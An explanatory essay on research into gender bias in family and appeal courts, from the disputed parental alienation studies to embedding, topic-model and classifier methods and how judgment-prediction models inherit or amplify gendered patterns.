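Jennifer Harman and Demosthenes Lorandos challenged Meier's study in *Allegations of Family Violence in Court* (2020). They listed 30 flaws in an earlier report on it and carried out their own study of 967 appeal rulings in which someone had alleged parental alienation or a court had found it. They published their hypotheses in advance and used coders who did not know the hypotheses. Ludmer reprinted their article for a British campaign in *Evidence of Parental Alienation for the Domestic Abuse Bill* (2021).

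Harman and Lorandos found that parents of either gender were more likely to lose custody when a court concluded that they had alienated a child than when they were only accused of it. They also reported that parents accused of alienation did not lose custody when the court found that the other parent had been abusive. This conflicts with Meier's results, in which 6 of 14 mothers lost custody after the court accepted both the abuse and alienation claims. Fourteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that such outcomes occur.

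Harman and Lorandos's most striking result was that fathers accused of alienation had 1.73 times mothers' odds of losing custody. Meier, Dickson and colleagues (2022), in *The trouble with Harman and Lorandos's attempted refutation*, replied that this came from a coding error. Using corrections that Harman and Lorandos had posted online, Meier and colleagues showed that the coding of 140 of 767 cases (18 per cent) confused alienation found by a court with alienation only alleged by a parent.

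The errors affected fathers more than mothers. Among fathers whom the data listed as only accused of alienation, courts had found alienation in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for mothers. Parents found to have alienated a child are more likely to lose custody, so the errors made it look as though courts were punishing fathers for accusations alone.

With the corrected data, the odds ratio fell from 1.73 to 1.55 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The corrected estimate still points in the same direction, though it is much less certain, so Meier and colleagues go too far when they call the original finding an artefact of the miscoding. The original calculation used 189 cases, not the 953 reported in the article, and the corrected one used 162.

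Two gender differences remained significant in the corrected data, and both disadvantaged mothers. Mothers accused of alienation were more likely than fathers to lose their cases, and courts were less likely to accept mothers' allegations of abuse than fathers'. Harman and Lorandos's data therefore do not refute Meier's claim of gender bias. They do not prove it either, because neither research team knew which parents were telling the truth.

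### Coding, sampling and definitions

The dispute about confusing alleged and proven alienation concerns how the cases were coded, so other researchers can settle it by rereading the rulings. Harman and Lorandos also objected that Meier's team had not explained who coded the cases or how they resolved disagreements. Meier and colleagues replied that their search terms and manual had been public for months before the criticism appeared.

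The disputes over sampling are harder to resolve. Harman and Lorandos accuse Meier's team of choosing "paradigmatic" cases that suited its argument and excluding many cases in which both parents alleged abuse. Meier and colleagues object that Harman and Lorandos looked only at cases involving alienation, and so could not compare mothers who faced an alienation claim with mothers who did not.

Both studies also rely heavily on appeals. Meier found that mothers lost custody less often in the trial rulings that no one appealed, so her rates of custody loss are probably too high for American custody cases in general. The reliance on appeals would distort her comparison between cases with and without an alienation claim only if the decision to appeal affected the two groups differently.

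The definitions differ too. Meier counted an alienation claim only if the court used that word. She set aside 304 cases in which a court had found similar behaviour but called it something else, while Harman and Lorandos included such cases. Meier treated an allegation of abuse as believed only if the court expressly found it true or there was a criminal conviction. Some of the allegations she describes as disbelieved may therefore have received no finding either way.

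Scholars also disagree, more fundamentally, about what alienation is. Meier sees the modern concept as a continuation of Gardner's syndrome, which she says treated mothers' abuse claims as false. Harman and Lorandos reply that Gardner never meant the term to apply when a parent had abused the child, and that most of his cases involved no allegation of sexual abuse. Sullivan (2023), in *Parent–child contact problems*, classes severe alienating behaviour as a form of family violence. Under that definition, a court may have to weigh one parent's violence against the other's, and Meier fears this will distract judges from physical and sexual abuse.

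Each side also assumes a different rate of false allegations. Meier cites research in which evaluators considered 50 to 72 per cent of child sexual abuse claims in custody disputes valid, and argues that courts must be rejecting many true ones. Harman and Lorandos cite a study of 7,672 child maltreatment investigations in which 12 per cent of allegations in cases with a custody or contact dispute were fabricated.

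The two claims are compatible. Both sides cite the same study by Nico Trocmé and Nicholas Bala in support. An allegation can lack proof without being a lie, and a parent can honestly misread a child's injury or behaviour. Rates of true and false claims from other cases cannot show whether a particular court was right, because cases that reach a published appeal may be unusually doubtful.

### Official guidance in England and at the United Nations

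An expert panel for the Ministry of Justice concluded in *Assessing Risk of Harm to Children and Parents in Private Law Children Cases* (2020) that family courts in England and Wales often minimised allegations of domestic abuse. It attributed this partly to the courts' strong preference for keeping children in contact with both parents. The panel relied largely on people who chose to submit evidence, so its report is more reliable for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

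The Family Justice Council, which advises on the family courts, issued guidance on alienation claims in December 2024. Under the guidance, a court should find alienating behaviour only if the child is resisting a relationship with one parent, that parent's own conduct does not explain the resistance, and the other parent's behaviour has contributed to it. A judge must therefore consider whether abuse explains the child's fear before blaming the other parent, though deciding whether abuse took place remains difficult.

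Reem Alsalem, the UN special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, went further in a 2023 report to the Human Rights Council, recommending that countries ban the use of parental alienation and related concepts in family cases. Supporters of the concept object that a ban would leave children unprotected from a parent who really is manipulating them. The English guidance avoids the disputed label but still lets courts consider the behaviour.

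### What evidence would settle the dispute

Researchers would need the full files of a random sample of custody cases, including settlements and trials that nobody appealed. The sample should include parents who made no allegations, to provide the baseline that Meier's study lacks. Police, medical and child protection records would help show how strong the evidence for each allegation was, although some cases would remain uncertain.

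Specialists could then assess the evidence without knowing the court's decision or the parents' gender, which would require removing names, pronouns and other clues, such as a pregnancy. If they rated mothers' and fathers' evidence as equally strong but courts accepted one group's allegations less often, that would be good evidence of bias. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 50 and 29 per cent, a study would need about 85 mothers and 85 fathers in the same situation, five times as many fathers as Meier had.

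Such a study would still not show whether the courts' decisions protected children. To find that out, researchers could follow children in places that assign judges at random, and compare later reports of harm to children whose judge often moves children to an accused parent with reports for children whose judge rarely does.

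## Gendered language in judgments and how it is measured

Judges may describe men and women differently in their written decisions even when the outcomes are similar. In the Portuguese case about a woman's surgical injury, the European court relied mainly on the wording of one judgment to find discrimination. To find out how common such wording is, researchers use software to compare which words appear near each other, sort sentences into themes or pick out stereotypes. The software finds differences between text about men and text about women, but these can reflect the facts of the cases, the judges' attitudes or both. In many of the older cases, for example, the men had jobs and the women looked after children.

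Published judgments can also be a small and uneven sample. In October 2021 the head of the family courts in England and Wales asked judges to aim to publish at least 10 per cent of their judgments, and said this would be a very significant increase, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Alarming prevalence’ of victim blaming in family courts, warn researchers* (2026). *Scratching the Surface* (Hayton, Quinlan and Sayer, 2026), a report for the campaign group Right to Equality, describes persistent gender bias and rape myths in 91 family court judgments. Those judgments can show that judges use such wording, but not how often they use it in the many unpublished judgments.

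### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

A *word embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes it from the words that appear near that word. "Court" and "tribunal" get similar numbers because writers use them in similar sentences, even if they seldom appear together. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, so each word can be drawn as an arrow from the map's centre to a point.

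*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the lengths of the two arrows. In this invented example each word has only two numbers, and each arrow is 5 units long:

- court = (3, 4), tribunal = (4, 3), banana = (−4, 3)
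- court and tribunal: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96
- court and banana: (3 × −4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0

The difference between two words also has a direction. Subtracting "she" from "he" gives an arrow that points from female to male, and subtracting "family" from "work" gives one that points from family to work. If a judge's writing links men with work and women with family, these two arrows will point in similar directions.

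Suppose "he" has the vector (4, 1) and "she" has the vector (1, 5) in the writing of two judges. The male-minus-female vector is then (3, −4), which is 5 units long.

| | Work | Family | Work minus family | Cosine with (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | (6, 3) | (1, 3) | (5, 0) | 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 |
| Judge B | (5, 6) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) | 0 ÷ 25 = 0 |

Judge A's writing has a strong link between gender and work, and Judge B's has none.

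### Gender slant among American appeal judges

Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024), in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, used this method to score American federal appeal judges for gender slant. (Ash and Chen also worked on the Indian study of in-group bias.) They calculated each score in five steps:

1. They gathered the majority opinions that the judge had written, from a collection of 380,000 opinions published between 1890 and 2013.
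2. They trained a separate set of embeddings on that judge's opinions. The program counted how often each pair of words appeared within ten words of each other. It then gave every word 300 numbers, chosen so that multiplying and adding two words' numbers gave a result close to the logarithm of their count.
3. They averaged the embeddings of ten male words, such as "he", "man" and "himself", and subtracted the average of ten female words.
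4. They did the same with ten career words, such as "company", "work" and "pay", and ten family words, such as "wife", "parents" and "son".
5. They calculated the cosine between the two resulting arrows.

One judge's opinions are a small amount of text for this method, so a few unusual sentences could change the score. The researchers therefore trained each judge's embeddings 25 times on random samples of the judge's sentences and used the median score. They also checked whether common male first names lay nearer the male end of the gender arrow than female ones did. Embeddings for judges who had written little often failed this check, so the researchers kept only the 139 judges with at least 1.5 million words, out of about 1,000 who had served.

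Almost all the scores were positive, with an average of 0.19. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say what the correct score would be. Half of the ten family words refer to men, such as "husband" and "brother", and this probably lowers every judge's score. The differences between judges therefore matter more than the level of the scores.

Some checks suggest that the score measures something real. Female judges scored about half a standard deviation lower than male judges, and judges born in the 1930s scored about three quarters of a standard deviation lower than those born before 1920. A law student compared pairs of opinions that both expanded women's rights and found less empathy towards women in those written by high-slant judges. Judges with a daughter scored lower than judges with the same number of children but no daughter, though this result rests on 98 judges and is only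 borderline significant.

The researchers then estimated how judges' behaviour changed with each extra standard deviation of slant, which is about 0.13 on the cosine scale.

| Outcome | Average | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes against expanding women's rights | 60.6% | +4.1 points | 1.6 to 6.6 |
| Votes to reverse female trial judges, relative to male ones | Women 15.7%, men 18.0% | +1.0 point | 0.2 to 1.8 |
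| Majority opinions assigned to a woman | 38.3% | −1.7 points | 0.1 to 3.3 fewer |

The votes in the first row come from cases about reproductive rights, sex discrimination and sexual harassment. The last row covers unanimous rulings by panels with at least one woman, where the most senior judge normally chooses who writes the opinion. Opinions bind lower courts, so writing them adds to a judge's influence.

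High-slant judges were also about 1 point less likely to cite any opinion by a woman. This result is weaker and disappeared when the researchers left gender-related cases out of the text they used to measure slant. The results in the table hardly changed in that test, so they do not depend on how judges write about sex discrimination and similar cases.

### What the slant study shows about causes

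Because American appeal courts assign judges to cases quasi-randomly, the study can estimate the causal effect of getting a high-slant judge instead of a low-slant one. Earlier research had cast doubt on random assignment in four of the courts, but the results in the table held without those courts.

It is harder to show that a judge's attitude to gender causes the difference. Ash and colleagues controlled for the judge's gender, age, religion, law school and appointing president, among other things, but some other trait could still explain both the judge's writing and votes. They also say they have no evidence that forcing judges to use less stereotyped language would change their decisions. A court that edited stereotypes out of its opinions might therefore lower its slant scores without treating anyone differently.

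General conservatism might also explain the link between slant and votes in women's rights cases. High-slant judges voted more conservatively in other politically divisive cases too, such as those about campaign finance, where the effect was about two thirds as large. But controlling for votes in those cases did not change the result for women's rights, and slant had no clear relationship with conservative votes in a random sample of all appeals. The score therefore seems to capture something about gender, perhaps among other things.

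Appeal judges overall overturned female trial judges less often than male ones, and almost all of that gap came from low-slant judges. High-slant judges overturned men and women at similar rates, so the reversal result does not show that they treat women worse than men. Without a separate measure of decision quality, the researchers could not tell whether high-slant judges were overturning too many of the women's decisions or low-slant judges too many of the men's.

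The effect on a trial judge's career is modest. The researchers estimate that a woman whose appeals went to judges with one standard deviation more slant would be 6.3 per cent less likely to be promoted to an appeal court than a man in the same position. Only about 6.8 per cent of female trial judges are promoted, so the difference is about 0.4 percentage points.

### The choice of words

Slant scores depend on which words the researcher chooses to represent careers, family and gender. In *Sexism in the Judiciary*, Noa Baker Gillis argues that many researchers rely on intuition and barely explain their lists. She tested this on 6.7 million decisions by American state courts.

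Baker Gillis first used a published list of eight employment words, including "salary", "office" and "career", and another team's list of gender words. The employment words leaned towards men by only 0.03, which was unremarkable because the lean of the 20,000 most common words in the collection had a standard deviation of 0.07. When she used only some of the words, they leaned towards women by 0.013. The gender list also contained family words such as "mother" and "aunt", which could have weakened the association between female words and employment for reasons unrelated to gender.

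She then built new employment and family lists from the court decisions themselves. She used pronouns and first names to sort sentences into those about men and those about women, and calculated which words were unusually common in each group. Leaving aside pronouns and legal terms, "office" was the most male word and "husband" the most female. She drew the new lists from the 250 most male and 250 most female words. The employment words now leaned towards men by 0.19 and the family words towards women by 0.22, or about 2.5 and 3 standard deviations from the average word, with every word on a list leaning the same way.

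That consistency was almost inevitable, because Baker Gillis chose words that appeared more often in sentences about one gender, then tested whether they lay closer to that gender's words in the same documents. Her method is good for discovering which subjects courts discuss in connection with men and women, but it cannot show that judges are biased. For example, "husband" may be the word most closely associated with women because many cases about women concerned marriage.

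A program that grouped the words automatically found associations she had not thought to look for. One group linked women with words such as "lewd", "unchaste" and "seduced", and another linked men with "shot", "killed" and "drunk". The subject of the cases affects these associations too. A court that uses "unchaste" may be quoting an old statute or insulting a witness, and the embedding does not distinguish between the two.

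Baker Gillis also measured the language in five-year periods over the past century. Employment words leaned towards men until about 1980 and have since been roughly neutral. The lean shrank as the share of women in the workforce grew, and that share statistically accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the lean. Any two steady trends will match well, so the figure does not show that one caused the other, but it fits the idea that much of the slant in old judgments reflects how people lived at the time.

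Ash and colleagues address part of this criticism, which predates their published article. They started from a standard dictionary of word categories and kept the ten most frequent words in each. They then repeated the analysis with lists of five to fifteen words, and the shorter lists gave less precise estimates. They also dropped one career or family word at a time and found that no single word drove their main results.

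### Topics in Australian parenting judgments

Researchers can also study which subjects judges discuss when they write about mothers and fathers. *Diversity on the bench* (Akand, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did this for Australian parenting cases from 2001 to 2021 using *topic modelling*, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. One topic might give high probabilities to "school", "weekend" and "holiday", and another to "income", "pay" and "tax". The program adjusts the topics and mixtures until they fit the words in the documents as well as possible. People then read each topic's typical words and name it.

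The researchers selected passages about a parent's capacity, which includes the ability to care for a child and to earn a living. They tried to keep only the judge's own opinions, leaving out quoted reports and earlier rulings. For each case, they combined the sentences about the mother into one document and those about the father into another, which produced 4,330 documents from 2,530 cases. They chose a version of the method that estimates how the share of each topic varies with the parent's gender, the judge's gender and the year.

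The model found 12 topics. For eight of them, the share differed between text about mothers and text about fathers:

| Topic | Some typical words | Mothers' share minus fathers' |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's care and decisions | mother, child, need | +16.1 points |
| Father's time with the child | father, child, contact | −15.7 points |
| Marital property | wife, property, contribution | +8.7 points |
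| Income and child support | husband, income, pay | −9.1 points |
| Evidence | evidence, witness | +1.4 points |
| Compliance with court orders | order, application | +1.1 points |
| Co-parenting arrangements | school, weekend, care | −1.3 points |
| Risk, abuse and violence | risk, harm, violence | −1.1 points |

The figures for the two money topics apply to male judges. The four largest gaps are in topics with "mother", "father", "wife" or "husband" among their main words. Text about a mother will contain the word "mother", so these topics would have shown gaps even if judges discussed both parents in the same way. In the other topics, the gaps are only about 1 percentage point.

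UNSW's press release, *AI reveals gender bias in family courts*, says that judgments treat mothers mainly as caregivers and judge fathers on their ability to provide financially. The findings on money topics only partly support this. Judges wrote more about income and child support when discussing fathers and more about property when discussing mothers, so the total attention to money was nearly the same for both.

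UNSW also says that courts praised fathers for even limited childcare but simply expected it of mothers. A topic model cannot detect praise, because it records which words occur, not whether the judge approves. The research article supports this point with individual cases. In one, a court was satisfied that a father could meet his children's needs with his new wife's help. Such cases show that some judges gave fathers credit for another woman's work, but the study did not count how often this happened.

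Another important gap in the method is that the researchers left out sentences that mentioned both parents, such as one that called the father a less impressive witness than the mother. About 30,000 sentences or parts of sentences mentioned both, more than were about either parent alone. A double standard would probably be easiest to see in direct comparisons between the parents.

Female judges wrote more about co-parenting, by 2.3 points, and more about money, while male judges wrote more about legal reasoning and about parents who wanted to move away. The model did not control for the type of court or the facts of the case, so some of the gap in legal reasoning could arise because more of the male judges sat on appeals, where judges discuss errors by the trial court. Akand and colleagues say their analysis cannot show whether any of these differences in language affected outcomes.

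Spanish research also suggests that male and female judges write somewhat differently. In *Language and the use of law are predictive of judge gender*, Font-Pomarol, Piga and colleagues (2024) trained a program to predict a judge's gender from about 100,000 rulings on homicide, housing and shared buildings. They averaged each judge's rulings and tested the program only on judges it had not seen, so that it could not succeed by recognising an individual's style. Given one male and one female judge, the program would tell them apart between 59 and 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

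Part of this success may come from when and where the judges worked. Women wrote 3 per cent of the homicide rulings in 2001 and 34 per cent in 2018, so a program could use modern vocabulary as a clue that the judge was a woman. In housing cases, facts such as the date and the court predicted gender about as well as the words did, though they did less well in the other two areas. Even if men and women do write differently, that would not show that they decide cases differently.

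### Who did what in Indian divorce cases

A program can also misread a record because it ignores grammar. Dutta and colleagues wanted to know whether their 17,306 Indian divorce cases described husbands or wives as violent more often. They began with the *word embedding association test*, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word *w*, it calculates:

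s(w) = mean cosine between w and the words in A − mean cosine between w and the words in B

The overall score is then:

(mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

If X contains career words, Y family words, A male words and B female words, a positive score means the career words are closer to the male words and the family words to the female words. Dutta and colleagues used ten unpleasant verbs for X, including "beat", "threaten" and "torture". They left Y empty because pleasant verbs such as "love" were too rare in divorce cases. With "husband" as A and "wife" as B, the score measured whether the unpleasant verbs were closer to "husband" or "wife".

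The score was near zero, but this doesn't show that the records described husbands and wives as equally violent. "Torture" appears near both "husband" and "wife" whether the sentence is "the husband tortured the wife" or "the wife tortured the husband", so the embedding places it at about the same distance from each.

The researchers therefore used a grammar program to work out who had done what to whom. In sentences with one of the ten verbs, they replaced the people with four invented words, for a male perpetrator, a female perpetrator, a male victim and a female victim. They then trained new embeddings, in which the unpleasant verbs lay closer to men as perpetrators and to women as victims. The first test used the same documents but could not detect this pattern.

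### A swapped-gender check

Dutta and colleagues also used an *inference model*, a program that decides whether one sentence supports another. For example, a sentence about several men playing football supports the statement that some men are playing a sport. For each unpleasant verb, such as "torture", they calculated the share of sentences that supported "A man tortures a woman" and subtracted the share that supported "A woman tortures a man". A positive difference means the records more often describe a man as the perpetrator.

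The model itself might have been biased about men and women. The researchers found signs of such bias in the kind of language models that these programs are built on. In a fill-in-the-blank test, a model called BERT gave "man" a probability of 0.71 as the person who guides a woman, but "woman" only 0.36 as the person who guides a man.

To measure gender bias in the inference model, the researchers ran a counterfactual test, in which they swapped the genders in every sentence and ran the model again. If the model is unbiased, the swap should reverse each verb's gap without changing its size, so the two gaps should add up to zero. If the gap for a verb were 0.40 with the original sentences and −0.13 after the swap, the sum would be 0.27. The model's score is the average of these sums over the ten verbs, ignoring their signs. It can range from 0 to 2, and the original model scored 0.27.

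They then looked for sentences where the model's answers before and after the swap were inconsistent. Two people labelled these sentences with the right answers, and the researchers added 60 of them to the training data in each of three rounds. The score fell to 0.18, then 0.11, then 0.10.

With the retrained model, men were the perpetrators more often than women for every verb except "misbehave". The average gap was 0.41 for verbs of physical harm, such as "beat" and "burn", and 0.19 for the others. The model's remaining bias is probably too small to explain these gaps. If the model is biased by the same amount before and after the swap, a score of 0.10 means it shifts a typical gap by about 0.05.

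An inaccurate model can also get a low score. For example, a model that never found support for either statement would score a perfect 0 but be useless. The researchers therefore also read 200 of the sentence pairs, and the overall pattern they found matched the model's results.

However, the model mostly counts allegations. It reads one sentence at a time, so it will count a wife's statement that her husband beat her even if he denies it in the next sentence and the judge later rejects it. Two of the researchers' examples don't show what the court believed. In one, a husband alleges that his wife slapped him and threatened to kill herself. In the other, a wife alleges that her husband drank every day and tortured her for more dowry, the money or goods that a bride's family gives to the groom's.

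The study is therefore good evidence that husbands are accused of violence more often than wives in these judgments. Husbands may well be violent more often, but the law could also affect the numbers, because a section of Indian criminal law specifically protects wives from cruelty in marriage. About 22 per cent of the judgments mention that section. The results also provide little evidence about bias among judges, since even a perfectly fair judge would have to record what each side alleged. Researchers studying how courts treat claims of violence need to separate the allegation, the reply and the finding.

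### Agreement between programs and experts

Some researchers train programs to find stereotyped passages directly. People must first label examples, and the program can only be as consistent as their labels.

In *Gender Bias Detection in Court Decisions*, Benatti, Severi and colleagues (2024) looked for gender bias in rulings by the state appeal court in São Paulo, Brazil. They labelled 160 of their 1,604 rulings on domestic violence and all 49 of their rulings on parental alienation. They counted a statement as biased if the judge relied on a perception about gender instead of evidence or law. One researcher identified the biased passages, and two experts in law and gender reviewed the work.

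The best programs reached a *balanced accuracy* of 88.9 per cent for domestic violence and 95.8 per cent for parental alienation. This is the average of the share of biased passages that a program flagged and the share of unbiased passages that it did not flag. But Benatti and colleagues chose the best versions using the same passages on which they report these results, which tends to inflate them. For parental alienation, the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 38 passages. The programs also classified their training examples perfectly, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The researchers had set aside other rulings for a final test, but there were too few to give a meaningful result.

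The numbers therefore show that a program can learn to reproduce one team's labels on similar text, but they do not measure how often it would match another expert's labels or how well it would work on text from a different court.

*Automate or Assist?* (Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues, 2024) tested agreement with experts more directly, using transcripts from the trials of women on death row in the United States. The stereotypes in these transcripts come mostly from lawyers and witnesses, not the judge. The study covered eight trials, with transcripts of 1,126 to 3,415 pages each. Assistants with legal training spent more than 300 hours marking four themes: the defendant's emotions, her sexuality, her supposed greed or deceit, and her failings as a mother. Each theme appeared in fewer than 1 in 250 sentences.

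The researchers trained a program on seven trials and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on all eight. Three lawyers with experience of death penalty cases then reviewed, for each theme, about 30 passages on which the program and the assistants had disagreed, without knowing whether the program or the assistants had marked the passage.

| Theme | Flagged passages that assistants had also marked | Marked sentences that the program found | Disputed passages on which lawyers sided with the program |
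|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 15% | 48% | 57% |
| Sexuality | 13% | 34% | 10% |
| Greed or deceit | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| Bad mother | 6% | 25% | 12% |

The lawyers saw only disputed passages, so the last column does not measure the program's overall accuracy. But it does show that some of the program's apparent errors were passages the assistants had missed. For emotions, the lawyers agreed with the program on 16 of the 22 passages that only it had flagged, but for sexuality they agreed with it on none of the 24.

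Some passages were difficult for the lawyers too. When a woman was on trial for killing her child, they debated whether a description of the crime stated a fact or attacked her as a mother, and they could not agree on about a fifth of the passages in that theme. Small differences in wording mattered. They thought "she has another baby" was neutral but "she now goes and has another baby" implied a judgement. Other passages made sense only to someone who knew the whole case.

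Both studies used small language models, and much stronger ones are now available. A stronger model could handle longer transcripts and make fewer simple mistakes, such as confusing a witness with the defendant. But it would not resolve disagreements among experienced lawyers about whether a remark is a stereotype.

The lawyers in the American study did not want the program to replace them. They would rather it flagged too many passages than missed relevant ones, and they found its disagreements useful for checking their own work. After seeing how often the assistants had overlooked claims that a defendant lacked remorse, the lawyers added a separate category for those claims.

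## How a model trained on past rulings learns gendered patterns

A judgment prediction program learns to forecast court decisions by imitating past ones. If judges favoured one gender, the program will usually learn to favour it too, even if its developers delete gender from the data. Some training and reporting methods exaggerate the courts' pattern, while others weaken it. Researchers have tried to remove gender from the numbers that represent legal words, but much of it remains in the relations between words.

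### From case facts to a forecast

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, built a prediction system from French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The data contain 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases, because each child has a separate ruling. Courts placed the child with the mother in 67.3 per cent of rulings and with the father in 22.3 per cent, and ordered shared care in the rest. The system works in four steps:

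1. A language model reads each judgment and fills in a form about the family. The form covers what each parent asked for, what the child wanted, any abuse or addiction, and each parent's work and housing.
2. The language model also records the outcome as mother, father or shared. This is the answer that the prediction program has to imitate.
3. The prediction program looks for patterns that link the facts to the outcomes in 80 per cent of the rulings.
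4. The program forecasts the other 20 per cent from their facts alone, and Zambrano compares its forecasts with what the courts decided.

If a biased judge gave custody to the mother and the model predicts custody for the father, the prediction counts as an error, and training adjusts the model towards the judge's decision.

Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, give a standard error measure for a question with a yes or no answer:

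error = −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

Here *y* is 1 if the court said yes and 0 if it said no, and *ŷ* is the probability of a yes that the program predicts. If the court said yes, the error is 0.11 when *ŷ* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *ŷ* is 0.1. Training searches for the version of the program with the lowest average error.

An invented example shows how training rewards bias. Suppose equal numbers of mothers and fathers ask for custody and have equally strong cases, but judges grant 80 per cent of the mothers' requests and 60 per cent of the fathers'. A program that predicts a 70 per cent chance for everyone has an average error of 0.611. A program that predicts 80 per cent for mothers and 60 per cent for fathers has an average error of 0.587, so training will push the model towards the second set of predictions. The errors would be the same if the mothers had stronger cases for reasons missing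 from the data, so the error measure does not distinguish a biased gap from a justified one.

Bias can also affect the facts on the form. Zambrano intended to use only information that people would have before the ruling, but the language model extracted it from the judgment, which the judge wrote after hearing the case. The form includes each parent's fitness and whether that parent is "invested" in the child. A judge who has decided to place a child with the mother may describe the father as less involved. The program would then learn from the judge's opinion as if it were neutral fact.

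### Four routes into the model

Gender can reach a program's forecasts through:

- the past decisions that it imitates
- proxies, which reveal gender indirectly
- data that are scarcer or less accurate for one gender
- associations that a language model learned from general text before any legal training

A model can be less accurate for women when the records include few of them, because training minimises the average error over all cases. Suppose a collection has 900 male defendants and 100 female ones. One version of the model is wrong about 10 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, or 120 people in total. Another is wrong about 13 per cent of each group, or 130 people. Training will favour the first version, although it is wrong about women three times as often as about men.

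Chalkidis and colleagues consider a program fair if its errors are similar across groups. Their four legal datasets include about 100,000 Chinese criminal cases labelled by the defendant's gender. For each of these cases, the program has to predict which of six bands the sentence length falls into. They tested several training methods designed to even out errors between groups. One gives extra weight to the group with the worst results at that point in training, and another penalises differences between the groups' errors. None of the methods guaranteed fairness or consistently reduced the gaps.

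However, equal errors for men and women would not remove bias from the decisions. A program that copied every ruling of a biased court would make no errors for either group, but it would be as biased as the court.

Data quality can also differ by gender. When Zambrano checked the language model against 500 rulings that an expert had labelled, it correctly identified 93 per cent of the trial courts' decisions for the mother but only 78 per cent of those for the father. The forecasts used the appeal outcomes, for which the figures were almost equal (98 and 97 per cent). Zambrano did not run the same check on the facts about each family, so the data on those facts could contain more mistakes about one parent than the other.

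Summaries can also lose information, which matters because a lawyer or a program may read only the summary. Deroy and Maity (2023), in *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries*, counted male and female words in UK Supreme Court judgments and in summaries of them. Expert summaries kept 9.1 per cent of both. With one set of instructions, an early version of ChatGPT kept 5.4 per cent of the male words and 6.3 per cent of the female words. The result for Indian judgments was similar, at 6.3 and 7.5 per cent.

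Deroy and Maity call this a slight bias. In the British summaries, the program raised the female share of all gendered words from 36 to 40 per cent. The counts do not show whether it left out anything important about a man or a woman. It may have kept more female words because the passages about women were more relevant, or because it repeated "the wife" where an expert would have used a name. A better test would check which facts each summary omitted.

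Finally, a legal program can learn gendered patterns from text outside the law, because developers usually build these programs on language models already trained on large amounts of general text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that word embeddings place computing terms closer to male names than to female ones. Similar stereotypes can appear in legal drafting. In *The biased co-counsel*, a study of AI-written defence arguments, the system tended to explain women's alleged crimes by their vulnerability in relationships and men's by calculated opportunism. This result does not show whether the system learned the stereotype from general text or from legal documents.

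### Why deleting gender leaves proxies

Developers can delete the gender field and every "he" and "she", but other facts may still reveal who is who. Suppose 100 mothers and 100 fathers ask for custody. Judges grant it to 70 per cent of the mothers and 40 per cent of the fathers, and pay no attention to parental leave. Most of the mothers took leave and most of the fathers did not:

| | Mothers | Fathers | Parents who got custody |
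|---|---|---|---|
| Took leave | 80 | 10 | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| Took no leave | 20 | 90 | 50 of 110 (45%) |

A program given data on leave but not gender will predict a 67 per cent chance for parents who took leave and a 45 per cent chance for the others. Its average forecast will be about 62 per cent for mothers and 48 per cent for fathers. Deleting gender therefore reduces the gap from 30 percentage points to about 14, although leave had no effect on any judge.

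The deletion also creates new errors. The program now gives mothers who took no leave a 45 per cent chance of custody, when judges would have granted it to 70 per cent of them. If the developers delete parental leave as well, part-time work or a gap in pension contributions may reveal much of the same information. With enough such facts, a program can often work out a person's gender.

A French study of alimony shows how hard it is to remove a fact's influence by deleting it. In *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony*, Muhlenbach, Nguyen Phuoc and Sayn (2020) used a database of 5,453 divorce decisions from 2013. Alimony here means a payment that reduces the difference in living standards between former spouses. One part of their program predicts whether the court will grant alimony, and another predicts the amount.

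The researchers ranked the facts by how much they helped predict whether a court would grant alimony. The location of the court scored 107, and the next most useful fact, the lump sum requested, scored 34. French law is the same everywhere, so they treated location as an *extra-legal factor*, something that should not affect the decision, and removed it. The program still classified 99.89 per cent of cases correctly, so they concluded that it did not need the location.

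Local habits may still have influenced the forecasts, because the remaining facts included any temporary support that a judge had ordered earlier in the same divorce, which could also reflect local practice. An accuracy of almost 100 per cent also suggests that some inputs nearly revealed the answer. In 1,524 cases the spouses had already agreed on the payment, and judges approved the agreed amount more than 99 per cent of the time.

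Muhlenbach and colleagues did not try to remove gender from their program, which records facts separately for the wife and the husband. Its formula for the alimony amount subtracts €7.86 for every euro of the wife's monthly salary and has no corresponding term for the husband's. This may only reflect that wives receive most alimony, but the program could also treat a man and a woman in the same financial position differently. The researchers write that programs trained on biased decisions should be expected to have the same biases.

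### How a forecast can exaggerate a pattern

A model *amplifies* a pattern when its predictions are more one-sided than the decisions it learned from. Suppose courts decided 100 custody cases with the same recorded facts, 65 for the mother and 35 for the father. A model that reports only the most likely outcome will predict a ruling for the mother every time, although the courts ruled for her in 65 per cent of the cases.

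Training pushes a tool that must name a winner towards always naming the mother, because that is right in 65 per cent of cases. Naming the mother at random in 65 per cent of cases and the father in the rest would be right only about 54 per cent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Training does not have this effect on a tool that reports probabilities, because the error measure described earlier is lowest when the forecast is exactly 65 per cent. Such a tool keeps the courts' split of 65 to 35, though a lawyer may still tell a client simply that the mother will win.

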